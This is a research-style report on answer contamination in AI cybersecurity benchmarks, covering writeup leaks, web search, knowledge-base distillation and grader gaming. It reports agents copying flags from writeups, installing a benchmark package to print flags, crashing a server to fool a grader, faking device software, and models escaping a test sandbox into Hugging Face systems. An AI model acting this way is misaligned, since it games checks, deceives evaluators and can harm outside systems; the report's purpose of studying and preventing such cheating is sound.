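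FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers, is an awkward case for judging by realism. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists it, along with cheat sheets, among legitimate uses of the internet in security tests. RSA encryption depends on a large public number being hard to factor, and anyone who knows the factors can compute the private key. If FactorDB has the number from the test challenge, perhaps because an earlier player submitted it, a lookup gives away that challenge's secret, much as a writeup would. Players use FactorDB routinely, so it passes the test of realism. Whether the lookup should count depends on whether the challenge was about factoring the number or about noticing that it could be factored.

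### Following a writeup without copying the flag

Three of the four definitions reject a writeup of the test challenge even with the flag removed, and the fourth, from Han and colleagues, does too if read loosely. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that would often accept such a writeup. Software searches the transcript for the first step in which the agent really exploits the target. The solve counts as genuine if the flag came from the target after that step.

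In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it went to the organisers' public code repository and found a writeup with both the method and the flag. Milner and colleagues classify the result as "looked-up", since the agent never attacked anything. But if the website had been working and the writeup had left out the flag, an agent that followed the writeup and got the flag from the website would have earned a genuine solve under their rules. Their test therefore shows that an agent can carry out an attack, but not that it could have found the attack by itself.

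*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates answers from the material around them. It ranks leaks from least to most severe: links to benchmark material, the question or its source without the answer, and the answer itself. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, an agent scored 97.5% where it had found the answer, 84.4% where it had found nothing more than links, and 61.7% where it had found the question text without the answer. The lowest score is more likely due to hard questions leading to longer searches than to the question text making the agent worse. These results have little bearing on CTF writeups, because a writeup still contains the method when its flag is removed, whereas an exam question without its answer contains no help.

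### Why the answer depends on the claim

CAISI's rules for CVE-Bench allow an agent to download the target's source code, because human researchers often do that, but forbid looking up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. CAISI's definition would seem to permit using a public exploit, since a real attacker can download one. Human researchers also look up exploits and analyses, so realism can't be the whole reason for the ban. The ban makes sense if the score is supposed to measure whether a model can write an exploit itself.

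Other work on known vulnerabilities sets different limits on what an agent may know. Zhu and colleagues gave CVE-Bench zero-day and one-day settings, which allow the agent different amounts of information, because attackers learn more about a flaw over its lifetime. *AXE* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test a system that checks whether a reported flaw is exploitable. The agent gets the source code and the suspected location of the flaw, but not the official description, the patch or any public exploit.

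The researchers worked out those locations from patches, advisories and public exploits, so the hint came from the answers. The hint is still acceptable, though a definition of leakage based on origin would wrongly count it as a leak. *AXE* presents the score as a measure of whether the system can turn a report with a known location into a working exploit, and warns that real reports may be less precise. The hint would be a leak if the score were meant to show that the agent can find flaws.

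*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) deliberately puts exploits from public security advisories in the agents' knowledge base. This is reasonable because the system's job is to reproduce known flaws, and a person doing that job would start with the advisory.

In *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), looking up information is part of the test. The agent receives only a CVE number for a flaw in a device such as a router, so it could hardly begin without web access. It has to identify the product, find the right version of its software, get that software running and trigger the flaw. Identifying the vendor, version and vulnerable function earns up to 15 of the 100 points for carrying out the task, and obtaining the software earns another 15.

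Angulo and colleagues' definition handles all these cases, but only if the evaluator states the claim precisely and before the run. "The agent solved 40% of the challenges" is too vague, because it could mean that the agent solved them unaided, with a library of techniques, or with everything an attacker could find online. If the claim isn't fixed in advance, a developer could choose it after seeing the transcripts and describe copied writeups as evidence of "open-web problem solving".

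### Contamination and misconduct

Some organisations define cheating by the agent's conduct. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid. Whether an agent cheated in this sense doesn't settle whether its score is valid. CAISI found that its Cybench instructions had never told models not to look up walkthroughs, so a model that did so had broken no explicit rule, but its score was still inflated. A model can also search for a forbidden writeup, find nothing and then solve the challenge on its own. Kouremetis and colleagues count such an attempt as cheating and leave the solve out of their clean total, although the score may be accurate.

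A system like CRAKEN could contaminate a result without any misconduct by the agent, because its software inserts hints automatically. *CheatBench* (2026), which places tempting shortcuts in front of agents, separates finding a lead to an answer from deliberately opening it. That distinction is useful for judging behaviour, but it doesn't help when a search preview displays the flag, because the agent then has the answer without opening the result.

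### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by which precautions fail to stop it. They first ask whether information reached the model in training or during the test. Information from training can concern the test item itself, the material someone wrote it from, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern that the item follows. These make four types, and anything obtained during the test is the fifth. Their own examples are mostly medical, but security has equivalents:

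| Type | Security example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct | The challenge and its flag are in the training data | Keeping the test private, or removing its items from the training data |
| 2. Derivative | The test is private, but the bug report behind it is in the training data | Tracking sources, or writing items that combine several |
| 3. Temporal | The model must predict which flaws attackers will use, and its training data includes news of the attacks | Using questions still unresolved at the training cutoff |
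| 4. Distributional | The puzzle is new but follows a very common template | Changing details that shouldn't matter and comparing scores |
| 5. Acquired | The agent opens a writeup during the test | Isolation, a clean environment and transcript review |

The order of the types is meant to show that the usual remedy for each one does not prevent the next. A private test can still rest on a public bug report, a test with carefully tracked sources can still ask about something that has since happened, and a question about the future can still follow a familiar template. Keeping a test private therefore prevents only the first type. To separate types 1 and 2, Angulo and colleagues ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. If so, the case is type 1, even if the model saw only a paraphrase or a translation.

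Type 4 is the least convincing form of contamination. People call it skill when a human player learns the same template by practising on hundreds of XOR puzzles. Angulo and colleagues accept that the boundary depends on what the test is meant to measure. They ask evaluators to choose in advance some changes that don't alter the required skill, such as new names or numbers, and to report scores on both the original and changed versions.

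Type 5 is what this report calls evaluation-time contamination. It includes knowledge-base leakage, because Angulo and colleagues go by when the agent had access and not by when somebody assembled the material. An index built months before the test still counts if the agent searches it during the run. They divide the type into levels according to the boundary the agent crosses:

- At level 5a, the answer is already in the test environment, for example in a configuration file or in the saved history of a code repository.
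- At level 5b, the agent finds the answer on the open web.
- At level 5c, the agent breaks out of the isolated environment to get it.

Cutting off the network prevents 5b but not 5a, and an agent capable of 5c can get around the cutoff. Level 5c is based on a single incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym test escaped their environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safety measures for the test. The incident shows that isolation can fail, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it will.

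### Why acquired answers belong to a run

For types 1 to 4, one can check a benchmark against a model's training data, and the result holds for every later test of that model. Angulo and colleagues call these types stable once the benchmark is released, which is a little too strong, since the next model will have newer training data. Type 5 depends on what happened in a particular run. If two teams test the same model on Cybench, one with network access and one without, only the first can have search-time contamination. Even then, its agent may open a writeup on one attempt and solve the challenge unaided on the next.

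A benchmark's publishers therefore can't certify that it is free of type 5, however carefully they build it. Only whoever ran the test can say what the agent could access and what it opened, so Angulo and colleagues attach their disclosure form to each reported score.

The category is still hard to apply. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers judge whether published evaluations addressed each type. For type 5, the readers agreed on 55% of 29 documents, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. After a clarification, ten of their 18 remaining disagreements were about whether type 5 could apply to the evaluation. The readers were coding what documents disclosed, not looking for leaks in transcripts, but the result suggests that evaluators need a more explicit rule for what counts as a way to reach outside information.

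### Obtaining the answer and gaming the grader

An agent can also exploit the grader to score without solving the task. CAISI calls this grader gaming and distinguishes it from solution contamination. On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request to put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it streamed random data to the server until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down, so the agent passed. The agent had learned nothing about the intended exploit, and cutting off its internet access would not have prevented this shortcut.

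Angulo and colleagues distinguish contamination from grader gaming by what the agent's action changes. Contamination changes what the agent knows about the answer, and the remedies are isolation and transcript review. Grader gaming changes how the grader treats an answer the agent already has, so the remedy is to fix the grader. For example, an agent that reads the grading script to find the flag is contaminating the test, while one that edits the script to accept any flag is gaming it.

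Agents can also fake success without finding an answer. In 45.3% of runs in ReproBench (He, Wu et al.), agents that couldn't get a device's real software running built an imitation of it and attacked that instead. A careless grader might have given them full marks. ReproBench awards no points for the final two stages unless the agent used the real software.

The July 2026 incident involved both problems. Within hours, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them answers without breaking out of anything. OpenAI later said the benchmark's published code made this possible. OpenAI first reported that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions, but outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader. Angulo and colleagues do not settle the dispute and recommend recording the two problems separately.

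### The cost of banning retrieval and of allowing it

Lee and colleagues describe a dilemma. Turning off retrieval keeps agents away from published solutions, but it also prevents a proper test of what they can do, because an attacker won't turn it off. A company that tests a model without the tools attackers would give it may release something more dangerous than the score suggests.

Underestimates caused by a poor agent setup can be very large. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that Meta's CyberSecEval 2 found a 5% success rate on buffer overflows, which Google's Project Zero raised to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. Those changes were to the agent's general design, so the example doesn't show how much missing retrieval lowers scores. CRAKEN's writeups produced only modest gains, which suggests that banning a knowledge base may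 sometimes lower scores only slightly.

Allowing retrieval on public challenges inflates scores. Lee and colleagues' agent solved nearly twice as many tasks with web search, and some of its flags came straight from published solutions. Success that relies on those solutions won't carry over to a company's private network, which has no published walkthrough. Some models also gain more than others, since one that searches aggressively will find more answers than one that works through the task itself. A buyer comparing the two for security work could pick the weaker one.

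Testing an agent both with and without search only partly solves the problem. Turning search off excludes legitimate research as well as copied answers, so the difference between the two scores doesn't show how much comes from each. This problem is much smaller when no solution exists online, which is why Lee and colleagues moved their tests to competitions still in progress. There an agent can search as freely as the human players do, although it may still find a writeup of a nearly identical challenge.

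## How test answers get into a fixed knowledge base

A fixed knowledge base is easier to keep free of test answers than the web, because its builders decide what goes in and nothing changes during the test. If they recognise a leaked solution, they can delete it permanently. But leaked solutions become harder to recognise as the builders process the material, since a document can lose its title, its source and finally its original wording.

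### Writeups of the test task

The most obvious source of leaked answers is a writeup of the test task. Anyone who downloads writeups in bulk will get those for benchmark tasks along with the rest. They are easiest to exclude during the download, while each writeup is still labeled with the names of its competition and challenge.

Quality filters reduce leakage only a little. Ji and colleagues kept about a tenth of the writeups they collected for CTFAgent, which lowers the chance that any particular solution is in the knowledge base. But they dropped writeups that were under 30 lines or relied on images and outside links, so the ones left were long, self-contained explanations, which are the most useful kind for an agent attempting the same challenges.

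Deleting one writeup may not remove a challenge's solution from the knowledge base, because several players often publish solutions to the same challenge. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a training environment for agents from a public archive of 658 challenges. They compared 8,361 writeups from CTFtime with the archive and matched 252 of them to 150 challenges, an average of 1.7 writeups per challenge.

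Duplicate writeups of a challenge can look different. One player might title a post with the challenge's name and another with the technique, while a third writes in Chinese on a personal blog. A search for the English title finds only the first, but an embedding model that handles both languages may place all three close together. Writeups are also spread across several hosts. The GitHub group CTFs, for example, has community-maintained collections for each year from 2014 to 2017. Builders who draw on several hosts should merge everything first, group the writeups by challenge, and delete the whole group for each test task. They need to do this before splitting documents into chunks, because a chunk from the middle of a writeup may not mention the challenge.

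### Copies of the challenge and of the benchmark

If an organiser reuses an old challenge under a new name, perhaps with a different flag and one or two changed constants, players will publish its solution under the new competition. A rule that excludes solutions from the original competition would then miss it. To catch the solution, the builder would have to compare the challenge's code and files, which change less than its title.

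Archives can separate a challenge from its competition in much the same way. pwn.college's *CTF Archive*, part of a teaching site from Arizona State University, offers 14 challenges from the CSAW qualifying round of 2017, one from 2020 and six from 2021. NYU CTF Bench covers all three years. Someone who solves one of these challenges on the site may publish a solution that describes it as a pwn.college exercise without mentioning CSAW. Zhuo and colleagues used this archive and had to remove three of its challenges by hand because their test benchmarks included them.

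A builder can also download the benchmark by accident, along with other code from GitHub. NYU LLM CTF's *NYU CTF Bench Setup* describes a public repository with a folder for every challenge. Each folder's metadata file holds both the challenge's description and its flag. The two will usually end up in the same chunk (CRAKEN's chunk size of 4,096 leaves plenty of room), so a search for the description returns the flag without any explanation of how to get it.

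Excluding that repository by name isn't enough either, because parts of the benchmark circulate under other names. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025), a competition for AI agents, uses a 50-challenge version called NYU CTF Lite. Its metadata files also include the true flags, and the rules only forbid contestants to hard-code them. A builder can stop this leak by checking the list of repositories for copies and derived sets before downloading them.

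### Records of earlier runs

A transcript of a successful run also contains a solution, including working commands. Stanford's AIMS database covers 15 leaderboard submissions to the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, and these submissions come with published agent transcripts. Someone collecting examples of agents at work could add the transcripts to a knowledge base without thinking of them as writeups. An agent that remembers its own runs, such as Co-RedTeam, creates similar records privately, so the evaluator has to clear its memory between tests on the same tasks.

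Transcripts can also preserve information from a writeup that an agent read earlier. Zhuo and colleagues gave models writeups to help them solve training challenges, then removed the writeup text from the saved transcripts. Two of the researchers checked a random 20% to make sure the agents' reasoning didn't repeat or paraphrase it. Even a transcript that passes this check may go straight to the right flaw because the agent had read where it was. That was harmless here because the challenges were for training, but such transcripts could reveal answers if someone reused them as a knowledge base for testing agents on the same challenges.

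### One leaked note from scraping to flag

The hardest leak to spot is a short note that a language model has distilled from a writeup. Suppose a benchmark includes an invented challenge called Night Ferry, in which a server sells numbered tickets and gives the flag to anyone who predicts the next number. Players get the server's source code, which calculates each ticket from the previous one:

xₙ₊₁ = (a·xₙ + c) mod 101

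Here "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. The constants a and c are in a separate file that players don't get.

A player who buys three tickets, numbered 20, 80 and 90, can work the constants out. Subtracting each ticket from the next cancels c:

(90 − 80) = a·(80 − 20) mod 101, or 10 = 60a mod 101

a = 17, because 60 × 17 = 1,020, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 101. Then c = 80 − 17 × 20 = −260, which is 43 mod 101. The next ticket will be 17 × 90 + 43 = 1,573, which is 58 mod 101.

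The player publishes all this after the contest, and the solution reaches a test agent in five steps:

1. **Scraping.** A program downloads the writeup. As a precaution, it deletes the name "Night Ferry" and anything that looks like a flag.
2. **Distillation.** A language model condenses the text into a note. The scenario is a service that issues numbers from a linear formula with hidden constants. The method is to recover the constants from consecutive outputs. The example payload is `next = (17 * last + 43) % 101`. As in CTFAgent, a model also extracts the vulnerable code and links it to the note.
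3. **Embedding.** Software turns the note and the code into vectors and stores them.
4. **Retrieval.** During the test, the agent opens the server's source code, and the system uses this code as a search query. The stored snippet came from the same file, so it ranks first, and the system adds the note to the prompt.
5. **Submission.** The agent buys one ticket and gets number 33. It calculates 17 × 33 + 43 = 604, which leaves 99, and sends that to the server. The server replies with the flag, and the agent submits it.

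The agent didn't have to work out that subtraction cancels c. The grader receives a correct flag, and the transcript shows a real attack on the server. Replacing the flag before the test wouldn't have changed the result, because the agent didn't use the old one.

Deleting the name doesn't hide the writeup from a text search either, and may make it easier to find. Suppose the agent's description of the problem has the vector (3, 1, 0) and the writeup has the vector (3, 2, 1), where the last entry reflects the name and other details of the contest. Their cosine similarity is 11/√140, or about 0.93. Deleting those details changes the writeup's vector to (3, 2, 0) and raises the similarity to 11/√130, or about 0.96. Real embeddings don't separate topics this neatly, but a name that doesn't appear in the query can't improve the match much.

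A retriever that grades its results, as CRAKEN's does, would probably return the leaked note too, because a solution to the agent's exact task should pass the graders more easily than advice from another challenge. Shao and colleagues also describe an optional setting, turned off in their experiments, that rewrites a query in about five ways and pools the results. This makes the search less dependent on wording, but it would also give a leaked note more chances to turn up.

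### Why a note can keep the solution

The distillation step in this example closely follows CTFAgent's. In their prompt, Ji and colleagues ask for general lessons but also, where possible, for a sample payload. They print one note in full, on blind command injection, and its payload is the same command used in the original writeup. That command is fairly generic, but on a challenge like Night Ferry, copying the payload would copy the hidden constants.

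Their quality check could make this worse because it scores each note on how accurately it reflects the writeup. That is a sensible way to catch invented facts, but a note earns no credit for leaving out details that would solve only the original challenge. The team wrote a prompt that forbids challenge names, variable names and function names, but they applied it to the quiz questions they made from the notes, not to the notes themselves.

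Excluding a test task's writeup before distillation, while its origin is still known, is safer than removing every payload from the notes. Payloads probably help an agent turn a diagnosis into a working attack, so removing them all would also discard useful material. A note without a payload still reveals which technique the test task requires, and on some challenges identifying the technique is the hard part.

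The CTF-Dojo experiments show that a writeup can help a model solve a challenge even without the flag. Zhuo and colleagues removed possible flags, put one matching writeup in the prompt wherever they had one, and told the model to use it only as inspiration. Across six models, the average number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217 out of 658. Only 150 challenges had a matching writeup, so if the writeups affected only those challenges, they led to extra solves on about a third of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 36.2% to 46.4%, while DeepSeek-V3 gained only 3.5 percentage points.

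The models could not have achieved this gain by copying old flags, because the researchers checked the matched writeups for leaked flags and some of the challenges generate a new flag when they start. The researchers gave the models the right writeup directly, so the experiment measures how much a leaked writeup helps once it is in the prompt. A writeup in a large knowledge base would help less on average, because a retriever might fail to find it.

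### How CRAKEN and CTFAgent separated store and test

CRAKEN's developers state a rule for keeping test solutions out of the writeup store, and CTFAgent's do not.

| | CRAKEN | CTFAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the store came from | GitHub and Hugging Face | CTFtime, more than 700 competitions |
| Where the test tasks came from | CSAW | picoCTF and CSAW |
| Stated exclusion | All CSAW writeups | None |
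| Material for an outside check | Published datasets | Published quiz; agent code on request |

CRAKEN's rule should remove any writeup labelled as CSAW, whatever its title or language. It could miss a post that gives only the challenge's name, a solution published as a pwn.college exercise, or a writeup of a reused challenge. Shao and colleagues don't explain how they identified CSAW writeups, so it is hard to judge how likely these misses are.

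The paper states no exclusion for its payload and code stores. The payload store has only two columns, for the code and the vulnerability name, so once built it could not be filtered by competition name. This matters little for the paper's conclusions, because both stores lowered the agent's score.

CTFAgent is harder to assess. Neither the main text nor the appendices mention leaving picoCTF or CSAW out of the knowledge base. The appendices break the writeups down by year, category and difficulty but not by competition, and the prompts contain no instruction about test tasks. The text gives only examples of the competitions the team used, including DEFCON, HITCON, Google CTF and UIUCTF.

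The paper therefore reports neither that the test competitions were excluded nor that any notes came from them. The team may have excluded them without saying so, or the filters may have happened to remove those writeups. When Ji and colleagues grouped the notes by subject, the largest groups were about buffer overflows (47 notes) and attacks on databases (45). Both are standard techniques that appear in many competitions, as one would expect in a store meant to teach general skills, but a note about a standard technique can still come from a test task.

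Outsiders could settle much of this by comparing the benchmark tasks with the quiz, which is public and draws its questions from the same notes. They would have to compare code and payloads, because the quiz prompt removed the names. They could start with the InterCode-CTF tasks that CTFAgent solved only with retrieval. Checking the complete system takes more effort, because Ji and colleagues release the agent's code only to people who fill in a form, which they say is to prevent misuse.

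The best evidence in CTFAgent's favour is that it also beat the NYU agent on the new challenges in picoCTF 2024. This suggests that leaked solutions weren't the only reason for its lead on the older benchmarks. Better tools may account for much of the lead, however.

That argument depends on the store being older than the contest, and the paper doesn't say when the team collected the writeups or whether the agent played while the contest was still running. DeepSeek-V2.5, the model that filtered the notes, came out in September 2024, months after the contest, so the final version of the store is newer than the challenges, though the team may have used an earlier version for the contest. The result makes it unlikely that CTFAgent works only by looking up answers, but it doesn't show how much of retrieval's 14-point gain on InterCode-CTF would remain with a store known to contain none of the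 benchmark's answers.

### Vulnerability records and threat intelligence

The problem extends to defensive work, such as spotting vulnerable code or classifying a newly reported flaw. Researchers often write test questions for these tasks from public vulnerability records, security advisories and the code changes that fixed the flaws. A security team would naturally put the same documents in a knowledge base. Angulo and colleagues say this happens constantly in cybersecurity, law and clinical genomics, because experts must document the correct answers publicly before anyone can build a test from them.

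Suppose a CVE record describes a photo viewer that copies a file name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. The record also gives the weakness type (stack-based buffer overflow) and a severity rating. A benchmark question might show the description and ask for the weakness type or the severity. A retriever that searches for the description will find the record, which contains the answer, even if nobody has published a solution to the benchmark.

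Questions about code have a similar weakness. A benchmark may label a function vulnerable as it was before a security fix and label the repaired version safe. The commit, the saved record of that code change, shows both versions. If the knowledge base contains the commit, an agent can compare the test function with the two versions instead of analysing the code.

Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) show in *MiST* how to trace these links, though for training data rather than retrieval. They trained security models on text that another model had generated from CVE records, advisories, code and similar sources. Before generating this text, they removed the CVE records behind two question sets, one on the underlying weakness and one on severity, in the threat-intelligence benchmark CTI-Bench. They also removed code records whose fixing commits appeared in the validation or test data of PrimeVul,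 a benchmark for detecting vulnerable code. Each commit has a unique identifier, called a hash, so a program can match them automatically.

Ovadia and colleagues paraphrase source documents in one part of their pipeline and, in another, have a model explain the severity scores and weakness types in them. If a test record had gone through these steps, the output could have explained the correct answer in new words with no CVE number attached. They later ran a filter that looks for 13-word sequences shared with the benchmarks, but it can miss a good paraphrase. Distilling writeups into notes creates the same problem, so builders should remove test material before paraphrasing, explaining or distilling documents.

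The team kept a log of the records it removed. Someone building a knowledge base could use the same method and publish the list, so that others could check that the test questions were kept separate. Excluding a whole source, as CRAKEN did with CSAW, is less practical here because the same public catalogue supplies both useful background and the test questions.

Matching identifiers can also miss answers. A vendor may describe a flaw in a bulletin without giving its CVE number, and GitHub's advisories have a separate numbering system. Developers often apply the same fix to several versions of a program, and each copy gets a different commit hash. A builder who removes only the commit listed in the benchmark could leave an identical fix in the knowledge base.

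## How agents find answers on the web or in the test environment

An agent with web access searches pages that nobody has vetted, and players keep posting new solutions. Evaluators cannot list every answer online, so researchers have mostly read the transcripts after the agents searched to see what they found.

### Adding web search to D-CIPHER

Lee and colleagues gave a web search tool to D-CIPHER, the planner-and-executor agent that CRAKEN is built on. In a revised prompt, they instructed the planner, in capitals, to start its plan with a web search, and included an example plan whose first step was to research "techniques and solutions" for the type of challenge. The agent could then decide whether to open any of the results, which it did with curl, a command that downloads a web page.

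The team ran both versions on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model had three attempts at a task and could spend about $3 per attempt. Averaged over the three models, the version with search solved 24.07% of tasks (130 of 540 model-task pairs) and the original solved 12.59% (68 of 540).

The team then counted 71 cheating attempts in the logs. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a writeup to work through the challenge. This imbalance is to be expected because many writeups include the flag, so an agent that opens one to learn the method no longer needs to carry out the attack to get it.

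Cheating could account for the entire gain of 62 solves only if nearly all the attempts to cheat succeeded, and on tasks the agent would otherwise have failed. Lee and colleagues don't report how many succeeded. They report cheating across the years of the competition, with clear evidence of it on more than a fifth of the tasks in both 2017 and 2018.

Two of the nine published examples of the agents' commands fetched pages from CTFtime, and three fetched blog posts. The other four accessed GitHub, including one that accessed a repository run by the group that publishes the benchmark. Blocking only CTFtime, the obvious place to look for writeups, would have stopped two of the nine.

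On a challenge called "1nsayne", the agent got the flag from the benchmark's own Python package instead of a writeup. It read the benchmark's online documentation, installed the package, listed every task in the test set and used the package to print the flag for the one it was working on. The package exposes the flags for the whole benchmark, so the same few commands would have worked on any other task. The agent may have recognised the benchmark from labels on the test server, which listed at least one challenge under "NYU-2023-Quals".

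The baseline in this experiment was oddly low. D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 10.6% of tasks in three attempts, while Shao and colleagues got 19.0% from the same agent and model when they tested CRAKEN. Technical failures may be part of the reason, since 39% of D-CIPHER's failed attempts ended because a program hung or never returned control. Copying a flag from a web page avoids that problem, so search may have looked more valuable here than it would with fewer such failures.

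### A search that found no answer

Lee and colleagues also describe a run in which the agent used search much as a human player would. The challenge, "target_practice", comes from the 2023 qualifying round. Its program reads a number the player enters, treats it as a memory address and runs whatever code is there. The program also contains a function that prints the flag, so the player only has to find that function's address and enter it. Because the program always loads at the same place in memory, an address found in the player's copy also works on the server.

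The agent searched for common types of CTF challenge and how to exploit them. The query did not name the challenge or the competition, and the results were a Wikipedia page, an introductory article and a teaching site called CTF101. On CTF101, the agent found a list of standard attacks on compiled programs, including ones that redirect a program to code the attacker chooses. It then examined the file, found the function and sent the function's address to the server.

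This search would be acceptable under all the definitions of contamination compared earlier, since it returned only general teaching material. Lee and colleagues write that the search contributed materially to the solution, but that is hard to believe, because the original D-CIPHER solved the same challenge without searching, by listing the program's functions and working out what the program did with its input. Still, the example shows that telling an agent to search doesn't necessarily lead to cheating.

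### Lookups without a search tool

CAISI looked for copied solutions in transcripts it had collected for other purposes. The agents had attempted Cybench's 40 tasks using a command line and Python, both with internet access. CAISI found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the web in three solves and OpenAI's older o3 in one. It found no such solves by the other nine models, which included Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1.

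In one of these transcripts, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs with curl and searched the text for the prefix that every flag from that competition starts with. One string matched, and GPT-5 submitted it on its next turn. The search returned the flag without the explanation around it, so the agent learned nothing about how to solve the challenge.

CAISI found something similar on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix old bugs in real open-source software. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the packages the software depends on. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix.

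Failed shortcuts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for flag guessing tried it on at least one Cybench task, usually by combining words or clues from the challenge description, but no guess was correct.

Milner and colleagues also used D-CIPHER, in its default form. They ran six models from 2026 on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF, and traced the origin of 1,056 recovered flags. Only 17 came from the model's memory or an outside source. Human reviewers attributed nine of these to memory, which leaves eight that the agents looked up.

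| | Lee and colleagues | CAISI | Milner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 180 (NYU CTF Bench) | 40 (Cybench) | 240 (four benchmarks) |
| Route to the web | Search tool and command line | Command line and Python | Command line |
| Instruction to search first | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| What they counted | Cheating attempts | Solves that used an online solution | Flags from an outside source |
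| Count | 71 | 4 | 8 |

Lee and colleagues probably found so many more mainly because of their prompt. Their agent had to search on every task, and the example plan suggested looking for solutions. CAISI's agents had to think of looking for solutions themselves, and many would have had no reason to while they were making progress on the challenge. In the Cybench lookup described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 went to the organisers' repository only after failing to reach the target.

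A search tool also makes writeups easier to find, because it returns a list of links in one step. An agent with only a command line has to guess a writeup's address, or query a search engine and pick the links out of the raw page. That difficulty would also explain why all four of CAISI's cases came from o3 and GPT-5, which CAISI describes as more recent and more capable than the other models. Four cases are too few to be sure, especially as CAISI ran some models more often than others.

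CAISI's low count can't be due to weaker models. Most of the models in Lee and colleagues' experiment were older than GPT-5, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also in CAISI's review, which found no cases from it.

NYU CTF Bench favours lookups more than Cybench does. Its challenges date from 2017 to 2023, while Cybench's begin in 2022, so players have had longer to publish and copy solutions. It also has more tasks, and its flags are available through an ordinary package installer.

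Finally, the counts measure different things. CAISI counted only solves that a person had confirmed, and it warns that its search could have missed others. Lee and colleagues counted attempts. Nobody has changed the prompt, the tool, the model and the benchmark one at a time, so it is unknown how much each one matters.

### Agents built to browse

OpenAI published the first detailed account of the problem from an AI company in February 2025, in its safety report for deep research, an agent designed to browse the web at length. OpenAI tested the agent on more than 100 public CTF challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional levels, running it 16 times on each. In many runs, the agent found the full flag or a crucial step in a writeup of the same challenge.

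OpenAI then removed those runs and recalculated the average success rate for a single attempt:

| Level | All runs with browsing | Contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The high-school score changed least, perhaps because the agent could solve most of those challenges without help. After the removal, the scores with and without browsing differed by less than the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing had raised the scores "primarily due to contamination".

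The filtered scores may slightly overstate how well the agent would have done without the writeups. An agent that looks up a solution when it is stuck might otherwise have failed that run, and removing the run leaves that failure out of the score. But OpenAI's separate test without browsing supports the same conclusion.

Some challenges leaked much more than others. OpenAI usually reports whether an agent succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, but it couldn't do so here because some challenges had fewer than 12 clean runs left. On those challenges, at least five of the 16 runs must have been contaminated.

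OpenAI also found runs that were hard to classify. In some, the agent came across part of a writeup, or the challenge's source code, without looking for a solution. In others, it looked for a solution but found only writeups of different challenges, which OpenAI doesn't count as contamination.

In the same safety report, browsing helped the agent legitimately on a set of virology questions whose answers had never been online. The agent scored higher with browsing because it found useful background information. The CTF result may therefore reflect the nature of CTF challenges more than browsing in general. When a challenge supplies all the files and the model already knows the standard techniques, the agent may find little of use on the web except the solution.

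In July 2025, OpenAI reported CTF results for its ChatGPT agent without browsing, "to prevent lookup-based solutions". Its PaperBench results suggest that having answers online doesn't always raise scores. In that benchmark, an agent has to reproduce published AI research from scratch, and OpenAI saw no improvement from browsing even though the papers' original code is on the web. An agent can submit a flag as soon as it finds one, but fitting someone else's code into a working replication still takes effort.

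DeepRed, a benchmark from Delft University of Technology, lets agents search the web but filters the results. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten challenges. Each challenge runs on a complete virtual machine, which the agent attacks from another virtual machine on a private network. The agent searches with DuckDuckGo, and software removes direct references to the flag and to known writeups before the agent sees the results.

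DeepRed awards partial credit for checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining a first foothold. The researchers took these checkpoints from public writeups, and every challenge had to have one. A leaked writeup would be especially damaging in DeepRed because an agent that found it would have something close to the marking scheme.

The filter seems to have worked. Al-Kaswan and colleagues hand-graded 60 runs by three models and found that it had removed everything directly related to the challenges, but a language model graded the 300 runs behind the published scores. The best model completed only 35% of the checkpoints on average, which also suggests that agents weren't following writeups. The team didn't run the agents without search for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filtered results helped.

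### Copies of quiz questions

Most measurements of search-time contamination come from quiz benchmarks, where an answer is easier to recognise than in a long hacking session. Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face.

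| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

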